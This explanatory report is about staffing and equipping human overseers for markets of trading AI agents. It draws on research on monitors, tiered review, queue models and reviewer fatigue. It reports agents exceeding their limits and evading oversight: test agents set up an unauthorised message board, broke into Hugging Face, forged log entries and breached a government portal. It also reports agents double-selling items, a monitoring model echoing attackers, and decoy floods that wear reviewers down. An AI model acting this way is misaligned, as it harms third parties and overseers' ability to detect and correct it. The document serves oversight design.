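# Certified human overseers for AI agent economies: training, powers and independence

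## What the proposal asks for and who the overseers would be

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment account, to act towards a goal over many steps. In an agent economy, agents with different owners trade with, contract with or delegate tasks to one another. Some of this trade already happens. In *agentic payments from the ground up*, Visa, a payment company that hopes to serve this business, lists agents that book travel, reorder stock, query data providers and buy computing power for their owners.

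Much of the theory comes from one group of researchers at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. They sort such economies by origin (built deliberately or emerging on their own) and by permeability, which is how much the sandbox economy and the human economy outside it affect each other. In a permeable economy, a fault among agents can harm people who have never used one. Without a change of course, the researchers expect an accidental and highly permeable economy to emerge. Their cautionary example is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers commonly attribute to automated trading algorithms.

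### One purchase, three agents

Suppose a wholesaler wants to know which olive-oil producers will have stock next spring. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a test market in which agents post tasks, hire one another, judge the work and pay for it. The wholesaler can buy this information through much the same cycle.

1. The wholesaler gives its buying agent the task, a budget of €200 and one condition: use nothing that a producer disclosed in confidence.
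2. The buying agent posts the job. Research agents answer with sealed bids, each a price and a short plan, and the buying agent picks one on price, plan and reputation.
3. The winning research agent belongs to a consultancy and has no stock figures. It hires a data agent, which belongs to a third firm, and pays it €30 for a table.
4. The research agent writes the report and delivers it.
5. The buying agent judges the report and pays. In Diagon the contractor is sure of half the agreed price, and the buyer decides on the rest without knowing the work's true score.
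6. The market records the payment, the reputations change, and the wholesaler orders its oil.

The second hire goes beyond Diagon, whose contractors run a temporary worker of their own instead of subcontracting.

Nobody at the wholesaler needs to look at anything between the first step and the last. The buying agent might shorten the brief when it posts the job and drop the condition about confidentiality. The research agent would then ask for current stock figures, and the data agent would sell the best it had, including one producer's private return. The producer's secret would be disclosed even though every agent had done what its customer asked.

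Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, explain this kind of failure with a term from organisational studies, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. In current AI models, safety filters and system instructions fix that range, so a model carries out a request that breaks no hard rule. A small misunderstanding travels further in a longer chain, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". This argument draws on human organisations rather than experiments, but it suggests checking the hand-over between two agents, which neither owner may be watching.

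Other harms show up only when somebody compares several deals. The data agent might have sold "exclusive" use of its table to two customers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, observed the equivalent in a simulated second-hand marketplace. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then had a model under test control 20 of the agents in each market for seven more days. Under ordinary instructions, all five tested models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, although each negotiation could look reasonable by itself. Every model did this more often when given targets and deadlines. Of the deals the tested sellers agreed to, 15.4% were confirmed as completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. That share rose to 33.4% when the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders. The simulated platform does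 not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so a stricter marketplace would prevent some of this. Even so, a record marked "completed" is poor evidence that a deal was sound.

Some harms can't be traced to any single deal. If a hundred research agents can see what jobs sell for, they may all settle on high prices without exchanging a message. Economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to do this, and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AI agents might coordinate on harmful strategies in the same way.

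### The proposal

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which appeared in December 2025, starts from the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first arrive as a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pool their skills, with no single model having them all. AGI here means a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. In the paper's example, which resembles the olive-oil purchase, one agent coordinates a financial report, a second searches for filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. Even readers who doubt the hypothesis may want the safeguards, since the researchers argue that groups of agents can do harm well below that level of ability.

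They propose four layers of defence:

- Market design sets the rules of trade, including identities tied to legal owners, tamper-proof records and circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measurement crosses a threshold.
- Baseline agent safety sets the minimum that each agent must meet to enter the market and stay in it, such as resistance to attack and a reliable external means of shutting it down.
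- Monitoring and oversight looks for new kinds of failure as they happen, through automated monitors, human overseers, staged attacks and tools for reconstructing incidents.
- Regulatory mechanisms bring in authority from outside the market, through liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power and international agreements.

The scheme depends on the layers failing for largely unrelated reasons. This condition is especially hard for human overseers to meet. If they see the market only through an automated monitor's alarms, they will miss anything the monitor fails to detect.

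The proposal covers the overseers in one four-sentence paragraph, section 3.3.2. It calls for human oversight of agent interactions by several independent bodies with authority to monitor and investigate markets, identify and investigate incidents, and intervene when necessary. The overseers "could be certified professionals with sufficient training", with appropriate tools and clear routes for escalating cases to someone more senior. The section adds that certified automated oversight may help people cover the volume of trade. It also calls for ways to protect human operators from manipulation, social engineering and information overload by groups of agents.

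In the paper's text, independent bodies "should" exist, and these "could" be certified professionals. The summary table omits the "could" and lists "Certified and trained human overseers with intervention authority", so citing the table as the proposal makes it firmer than the text supports.

Other parts of the paper describe some of the overseers' duties and powers. Overseers would trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents to the decision that began it. They would have access to a restricted register of vulnerabilities and incidents. Authorised overseers could stop a single action or a whole agent, and the market would have to track any work the agent had delegated so that it could be stopped too. When a circuit breaker trips, somebody must classify the anomaly before full trading resumes. Tomašev and colleagues also want to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention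 from market participants, because capable agents would otherwise stay just below the threshold. An overseer who knows those conditions has information worth money to the firms under supervision, so independence is a practical concern from the start.

The paper omits most of what a founder would need. It provides no syllabus or examiner, names no law that would let an overseer stop an agent over its owner's objection, and does not say who would pay the overseers. Its closest approach to an institutional model is a passage on "regulatory markets", in which licensed private bodies such as auditors and insurers compete to provide oversight, but it does not explain how these bodies would stay independent of their customers. To prevent capture, where powerful interests or the agents themselves gain control of the central machinery, the paper calls for arrangements that keep the governors accountable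 and incorruptible, but leaves their design open. These gaps are reasonable in a research agenda about a future large-scale network, and the researchers acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

### Overseers, users, auditors and evaluators

"Human in the loop" covers several jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven things the person may do, including setting the goal, confirming a transaction, intervening during execution and investigating an incident. Four roles need separate names.

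| Role | What the person examines | When | What the person can do | In the olive-oil purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who approves steps | The next action of their own agent | Before it happens | Allow, change or refuse it | Confirms the payment for the report |
| Overseer | Agents in operation, often with several owners | While they run | Slow, hold or stop them | Notices that the data agent sold "exclusive" use twice, and holds its sales |
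| Auditor | Records and controls | Afterwards or at intervals | Report findings | Checks whether the consultancy records its customers' conditions |
| Evaluator | A model or agent under test | Usually before release | Report what it can do and how it fails | Tests whether the research agent passes conditions on |

An embedded evaluator does the evaluator's work from inside an AI company, with access to its systems and staff. Overseers and auditors differ less than the table suggests, because overseers also conduct investigations under section 3.3.2. Intervention authority sets the overseer apart. This is the recognised right, with the technical means, to slow, hold or stop agents without the supervised firm's consent.

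A watchful user cannot replace an overseer. The wholesaler sees only one end of the chain and has an interest in getting its report. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the same conflict in a manager who uses an AI hiring tool to find the best candidates and is also supposed to guard against its unfairness. When these duties conflict, fairness tends to suffer. A firm's own operations staff see more of the chain but have a similar conflict of interest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines oversight as keeping agent activity visible enough for "operationally responsible humans" to interpret it and intervene. This definition describes the activity well but does not specify whose interests those humans should serve.

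Approving each action is also a different task from supervising a running system. An approver must agree to every step before it happens, while a supervisor watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, holds that approving every action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of work. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action, along with monitoring, review in batches and help from AI. Users seem to move from approval to supervision on their own. The report cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic which suggest that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often, and also interrupt them more often.

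*Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that humans often won't be able to oversee agents in real time, because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and concludes that guardrails must be in place beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work once an agent has taken an irreversible step, and that close oversight can cost so much that it removes the reason for using agents. A workable system would probably require approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, use automatic rules for activity too fast for people to follow, and have overseers watch for patterns that develop over minutes or days. Overseers might catch a seller who sells the same "exclusive" data twice, for example, if someone can see both contracts.

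### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues turn the vague demand for "meaningful" oversight into a definition that a founder can check. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they require an effective overseer to meet four conditions. The overseer must have an available action that would avert the harm (causal power), know that the risk is present and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

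Causal power corresponds to the powers of the post. Someone who can only observe does not qualify, and neither does someone with a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work. An overseer who spots the double sale but can only write to the data firm is in nearly the same position.

Epistemic access depends partly on training, which can teach overseers to understand what the agents are doing, what can go wrong and what each intervention will cause. Overseers also need to see the records, which training can't provide. In the purchase, each of the three firms holds its own set.

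Self-control corresponds to working conditions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Lack of sleep has a similar effect. Fitting intentions correspond to independence, but not completely, because a bored or demoralised overseer may also stop trying. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but notes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Preventing that is the responsibility of whoever appoints and pays the overseers.

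The pairing is only a guide. Sterz and colleagues think that training can help with all four conditions, and that time pressure can damage two at once. If overseers have only a split second to override an action, they have neither the knowledge to decide nor, in practice, the power to act. A duty to justify their decisions may keep overseers attentive, but it may also discourage them from intervening if they would then have to file a report.

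The first three conditions in the definition together amount to moral responsibility, so a person who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not responsible for the harm, whatever their employment contract says. A licence that made overseers liable without giving them a working means of stopping an agent would produce scapegoats. A founder cannot learn from the definition how much power or knowledge is enough, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague to allow for different settings. They also write mostly about one system and the person in charge of it. With three owners in the chain, the consultancy's own overseer could satisfy every condition for the research agent and still have no control over the data agent. This is the practical case for bodies that supervise the market as a whole.

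### Whether the post exists

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares rules in its chapters on interruption and human oversight. These rules place duties on systems and on the organisations that build or run them, but none creates a licensed post of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow human intervention, a Chinese framework calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations, and under Singapore's framework, organisations should decide which actions need a person's approval. Where agents work across company boundaries, the report's guidance makes whoever operates the software that coordinates them responsible for coherent oversight. That operator is an interested party, unlike the independent body of section 3.3.2.

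The first live agent marketplaces have introduced some controls on their own, combining tests of agents with rules on registration, rate limits and failed deals, according to *The Market Is the Reward* (2026). These rules belong to DeepMind's first layer, market design, and do not by themselves provide for a certified human overseer. The Singapore comparison covers risk management, not occupational licensing, so an exchange or a payments regulator may already employ someone who does this work under another title.

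## Deciding what people must watch and how many people that takes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on a test of hacking skill. The case is simpler than an agent economy because the agents had a single owner and nothing to trade, but it left an unusually detailed record of how much a large group of agents can do in a few days and how long people may take to understand what they did.

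Three outside researchers examined that record at OpenAI's offices, on terms agreed with the company. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had gathered on a message board that agents set up without permission. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

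OpenAI published most of the dates in a technical report on the incident in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The team and its managers |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced odd network activity to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | The responders on call |
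| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and took it offline | Leaders of incident response, who did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Whoever approved the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face's staff, who cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
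| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | Any AI company that could check its own agents |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to connect their agents with the intrusion on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day | OpenAI's responders, who stopped the tests |

Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of the live systems to 11 July. Whichever date is used, the agents' owner learned of its part in the attack a week after the attack ended.

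A larger staff might not have changed this. People at OpenAI looked at the agents' conduct three times before the break-in, and the responders of 27 June could have advised stopping the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. Overseers therefore need to know clearly what should make them stop a run, and they need enough colleagues to notice it.

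The delay can be much longer. In a case reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June. OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The agency's staff first saw the email on 11 September, 84 days after the breach.

### Reading the record

Spending one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would take one person about 1,167 hours, or 146 eight-hour days. That estimate is low, because around 6,000 of the items were files and because it leaves out the agents' own transcripts. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each were only one million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript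 and about 37 working years for all of them.

The investigators had six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents and spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the excerpts made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to defer to the agents on many points.

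Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. Founders have less money and no end date, and they must choose every day between working faster with AI and working more slowly with fewer errors.

### Tiered review

The usual way to ration human attention is tiered review, in which each tier deals with what it can and passes on the rest.

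1. Automatic rules allow or block actions on fixed grounds, such as a spending limit or a list of forbidden tools. They work instantly and involve no judgement.
2. Automated monitors, which are often AI models themselves, score the remaining actions or read the agents' messages, and raise an alarm when something looks wrong.
3. Overseers examine the cases that the monitors escalate, and send the hardest ones to a senior colleague.

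In the olive-oil purchase, a rule would check that the buying agent stayed within its €200 budget. A monitor could compare the wholesaler's brief with the job the agent posted and flag the missing condition about confidential data. An overseer would then decide whether to hold the purchase.

OpenAI has introduced a version of this since July. Automated monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alarms page somebody at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test went on because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test when nobody answers. The company claims, in hindsight, that its current monitors would have paged the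 security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but the outside investigators did not check this estimate.

The hardest design decision is what to escalate. The case is strongest for irreversible actions, such as deleting records, making a payment that no bank can recall or disclosing a secret. A large sum is the obvious second reason to escalate, but a rule based on value would have missed the disclosure in the olive-oil purchase, where the data cost only €30. Agents can also split one large payment into many small ones, so a rule on sums needs running totals for each owner. Those totals require the market to have a record of who owns which agent.

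New behaviour is a vaguer reason to escalate a case, but a more important one. An agent may contact agents it has no reason to know, or use a tool in a way nobody intended. Behaviour like this triggered the alert of 27 June. In a young market almost everything is new, so a monitor that escalates all new behaviour will send overseers more cases than they can handle until it has a reliable baseline for ordinary trade.

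Those three grounds all depend on somebody having foreseen what danger looks like. Random sampling doesn't, so a service should set aside some of its time to review a random sample of the actions that the rules and monitors passed. Such a sample can show that a monitor is failing badly, but it can't show that the monitor catches nearly everything, because rare harm is easy to miss. If overseers examine 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) gives 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful. In a market with two million actions a day, there could still be almost 2,000 harmful ones daily.

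A case should also group linked actions, across several deals if necessary, so that overseers can spot abuses such as the double sale of "exclusive" data. Somebody must therefore hold the records of several owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings by who can act: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The Hugging Face attack arose in the first and easiest setting. A market overseer will usually work in the second, and can review whole deals only if the shared rules require members to hand over their records.

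### How many overseers a market needs

The number of overseers on duty follows from five quantities:

overseers on duty = agents × actions per agent × share escalated × hours per case ÷ productive hours per shift

A hypothetical market has 10,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, or two million actions a day. If the rules and monitors escalate 0.1% of these, people receive 2,000 cases, which take 200 hours to review at six minutes each. An eight-hour shift may contain five productive hours after breaks, handovers and paperwork, so the market needs 40 overseers on duty each day. The market never closes and an employee works about 220 days a year, so the service must employ about 67 people (40 × 365 ÷ 220).

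These inputs are illustrative, and the number of overseers changes in proportion to each of them. If the monitors escalate 1% of actions, the service needs 400 overseers on duty and about 664 employees. If a case takes half an hour instead of six minutes, the original 40 overseers on duty become 200. Six minutes may well be too short for cases that involve several agents, given how much context the investigators at OpenAI needed to understand a single message.

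Forty is also too few for a reason that the formula hides. It keeps every overseer busy for every productive minute, and a queue with no slack never clears. The simplest queue model has one overseer, cases that arrive at random moments and review times that vary randomly around an average. If ρ is the overseer's load, meaning the share of productive time that cases take up, then:

average wait before review = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × average review time

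With six-minute cases, the wait is six minutes at half load and 54 minutes at 90% load. The table applies this to the market of 10,000 agents.

| Load on each overseer | On duty each day | Employed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 133 | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 50 | 83 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 45 | 75 | 54 minutes |
| 100% | 40 | 67 | Grows without limit |

These waits apply when each overseer has a separate queue. Under the same assumptions, ten overseers sharing one queue at 90% load would start the average case after about four minutes instead of 54. This is an argument against giving each overseer a fixed list of firms, although someone who knows a firm well may need less time per case.

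A queue model of this kind is of little use during an attack, because it assumes that cases arrive independently. If 700 agents each set off one alarm in the same hour, the alarms would create 70 hours of work, and ten overseers would need seven hours to clear them even if they did nothing else. Hiring enough people for such a peak would leave most of them idle on ordinary days. It makes more sense to have the monitors group related alarms into a single incident, to let circuit breakers slow trade in the meantime, and to keep trained people on call, including at weekends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that intruders spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alarms to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

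Robotics offers a different way to estimate staffing. "Fan-out" is the number of robots that one operator can manage at once. In its simplest form it depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to set it right:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, one operator can manage five robots. This calculation suits machines that work separately and visibly slow down or stop when they need help.

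Trading agents differ on both counts. A neglected agent may keep performing well by its owner's measure while it harms somebody else, so its neglect time looks long when it should look short. Agents also affect one another. Of 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. An operator who had expected separate problems to arrive at a steady rate would have faced hundreds at once. The number of possible relationships also grows much faster than the number of agents. There are 719,400 pairs among 1,200 agents. Most pairs never interact, but an overseer cannot know in advance which ones will matter. Fan-out might still help to plan how many interventions one person can carry out at a time, once somebody has found the agents that need stopping.

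### Why more escalation can make oversight worse

A service with a long queue can hire people or escalate less. Turan (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that escalating less is sometimes safer as well as cheaper. Turan built an automated monitor for coding agents and tried it on 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action at or above a chosen threshold went to a reviewer.

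Even the labels are open to dispute. Turan had an AI model judge the same 125 actions in three roles, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Since all three reviewers were AI personas, a founder can't use this figure to predict how far trained people would agree. But the result suggests that a service should write down how much risk it accepts, because the personas differed mainly on that.

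The claim about escalation comes from a simulation. Turan assumes a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C cases and then grows less reliable with each further case:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of cases that have reached the reviewer so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action that arrives as case 45. If the monitor had held back 20 harmless cases, the same action would have arrived as case 25 and the reviewer would certainly have caught it. But a monitor that holds back too many cases lets dangerous actions through without review, so the safest setting is somewhere between holding back too few and too many.

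In the simulation with a capacity of 25, the best setting was to escalate 64% of the actions. It let through 42% of the dangerous ones, against 57% when the monitor escalated everything. Doubling the capacity to 50 raised the best rate to 72%, which let through 22% of the dangerous actions, against 39% under full escalation. All of these results are terrible, partly because the monitor was weak. On this set, it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too.

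An attacker can exploit the same decline by hiding one harmful action among many dull ones. In Turan's simulation, the attacker had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless decoys when the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions. With a monitor that escalated 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 decoys. In a market, an attacker might easily produce decoys, since one owner can run many agents.

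*Oversight Has a Capacity* reports a simulation, as Turan acknowledges, not a study of working reviewers. No person reviewed the escalated actions, and the result follows directly from the assumed decline. The formula doesn't allow for rest. It also holds the number of reviewers fixed, so a founder can't use the simulation to decide whether to escalate less or hire more. The best rates, 64% and 72%, come from a set of mostly difficult actions and would make no sense for ordinary trade, where nearly everything is routine.

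The simulation still shows how much depends on the number of cases an overseer can review before reliability starts to fall, which nobody has measured. In the staffing example, each overseer at full load handles 50 cases a shift. If reliability began to fall after 25 cases, as Turan assumes, overseers would miss about 13% of dangerous cases spread evenly through the shift, and half of those that came last. If it began to fall after 50, they would miss none. Finding out how quickly real reviewers tire, and what else biases them, requires evidence from people.

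### Leaving most of the watching to automated monitors

Automated monitors can read every action, at any hour, and at closer to the agents' speed. Hugging Face's experience supports using them. An AI system that sorts the company's security alerts first detected the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 logged events, and Hugging Face says this reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI reports that an AI reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs from the incident that it tested. These were preliminary experiments on runs OpenAI already knew were bad, so they reveal little about how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary work.

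Cost supports the same conclusion. If an overseer costs €80,000 a year including overheads, the 67 employees in the staffing example would cost about €5.4 million a year, or roughly €7 per case. The data agent in the olive-oil purchase earned €30 for its table. One human review would take almost a quarter of that, so few firms would pay for it voluntarily.

Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, develop this into a general argument. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as AI models improve, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because verification depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. A firm that skips the checks keeps the whole saving, while other people bear part of the loss when something goes wrong, so each firm may find it rational to deploy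 unverified agents. Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced checkers to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work in which people used to learn the trade.

The argument is economic theory, and the second cost may fall faster than the argument implies. Hugging Face's log analysis made verification cheaper by trusting AI agents to read the logs, but somebody must still check whether that trust is justified. The argument is stronger on incentives. If firms gain by skipping checks that benefit others, they will buy too little oversight unless the market's rules require it.

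The main objection to automated monitors is that they can share the errors of the agents they watch. OpenAI's investigators had this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, a model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look innocent. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

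A founder who counted those two readings as a double check might have overestimated the protection they gave. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still miss 10% if they make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds only expense. The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, although they found no specific instance of it lying.

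Using a model from another developer should reduce the overlap but probably won't eliminate it, because developers train their models on similar material and in similar ways. Hugging Face switched models only because the commercial ones it tried first refused the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's log of attack commands from an attack. Its staff then used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. An overseer service should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

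Monitors and people also rely on the same records, which agents may tamper with. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledge that better forgeries would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, though the two accounts may refer to different logs. Overseers are safer relying on records that agents cannot write to, such as the bank's own list of payments.

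On this evidence, monitors should do nearly all of the reading. People should decide what the monitors look for, judge the cases they escalate and check a sample of what they pass. Overseers should read the original records for that sample, even though this is slow, because the check is much less useful if they see only a monitor's summary.

People outside the market provide another check, since their reports do not depend on any monitor. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. But victims do not always notice. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government's own systems had failed to detect the Medicare breach. OpenAI's warning then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that the agency's security staff checked once a day. An overseer service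 needs a public address for such reports and someone on every shift to read them.

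## How people fail when they oversee AI agents

The staffing estimates assume that an overseer who opens a harmful case will recognise the harm. Experiments on people who work with AI agents suggest that overseers often miss it, even when they have time and know the subject. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Failure | How it happens | What a supervisor might notice | Where most of the evidence comes from |
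|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | A person accepts what an automated system says or does without enough checking | The overseer agrees with the monitor as often when it is wrong as when it is right | Experiments on AI advice, and some on coding agents |
| Fading attention | Little happens for a long time and the mind wanders | Slower responses and more misses late in a watch | Older research on watchkeeping and automation |
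| Approval fatigue | Requests come so often that saying yes becomes a habit | Shorter reviews, fewer questions, long runs of approvals | Experiments and usage data on coding agents |
| Loss of the picture | Agents do more than a person can follow | The overseer can't say what the agents are doing or what a stop would affect | Older research on automation, and interviews with programmers |
| Loss of skill | People stop practising the work that agents now do | The overseer can't check a result without an AI system's help | Studies of people who use AI for their own work |
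| Persuasion | The agent's account of its conduct takes the place of evidence | The overseer's notes repeat the agent's explanation and cite no other record | Studies of chatbot users |

### Missing a hidden fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch faults in an agent's finished work. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, could all program in Python, though six were beginners and only seven rated themselves advanced. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In every round the agent produced one correct program, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a hidden fault that the checks did not detect. Programs had to pass the checks before participants could hand them in, but the instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

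The researchers had usable results for 71 programs with hidden faults. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of them, or 39%.

| Task | Hidden fault | Caught | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members who attended a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
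| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Combine duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

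Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the fault. In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5. Participants probably based their confidence on plausible code and passing checks, which looked the same whether or not the program was right. One participant reported assuming the solution was correct for those reasons, and others asked the agent to test its own work.

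In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 of these, the extra check was generic, such as running the supplied example again, which could not reveal an ignored refund. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should be zero. In 40 cases, participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. Participants missed what the evidence meant in five of these cases, recognised it in 30, and repaired the program in 26. Two further repairs came about in other ways.

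Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although some of the difference must be time spent repairing the fault. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they caught the fault, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A supervisor who judged overseers by how much they typed could therefore reward the wrong people. Eye movements and heart measurements were no better guides. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each rating with the same person's others.

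A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a program that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The overall detection rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, as the table shows, so a founder can't assume it is typical. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences. On the other hand, four of every six programs began with a fault. Overseers of ordinary trade will meet harmful cases much less often, so they will have less reason to look closely at any one case.

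### Approving by habit

Coding agents commonly ask their users for permission before they run a command, and these requests provide the best data on approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

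Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. People acting as a second line of defence would need to catch what the monitor misses, but the testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands that got past the monitor seem to have been harder for people too.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the monitor, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, and people who get through 50 requests in a session may already be quicker to click than others. Still, these limitations don't easily account for such a large failure, because the command was meant to look dangerous.

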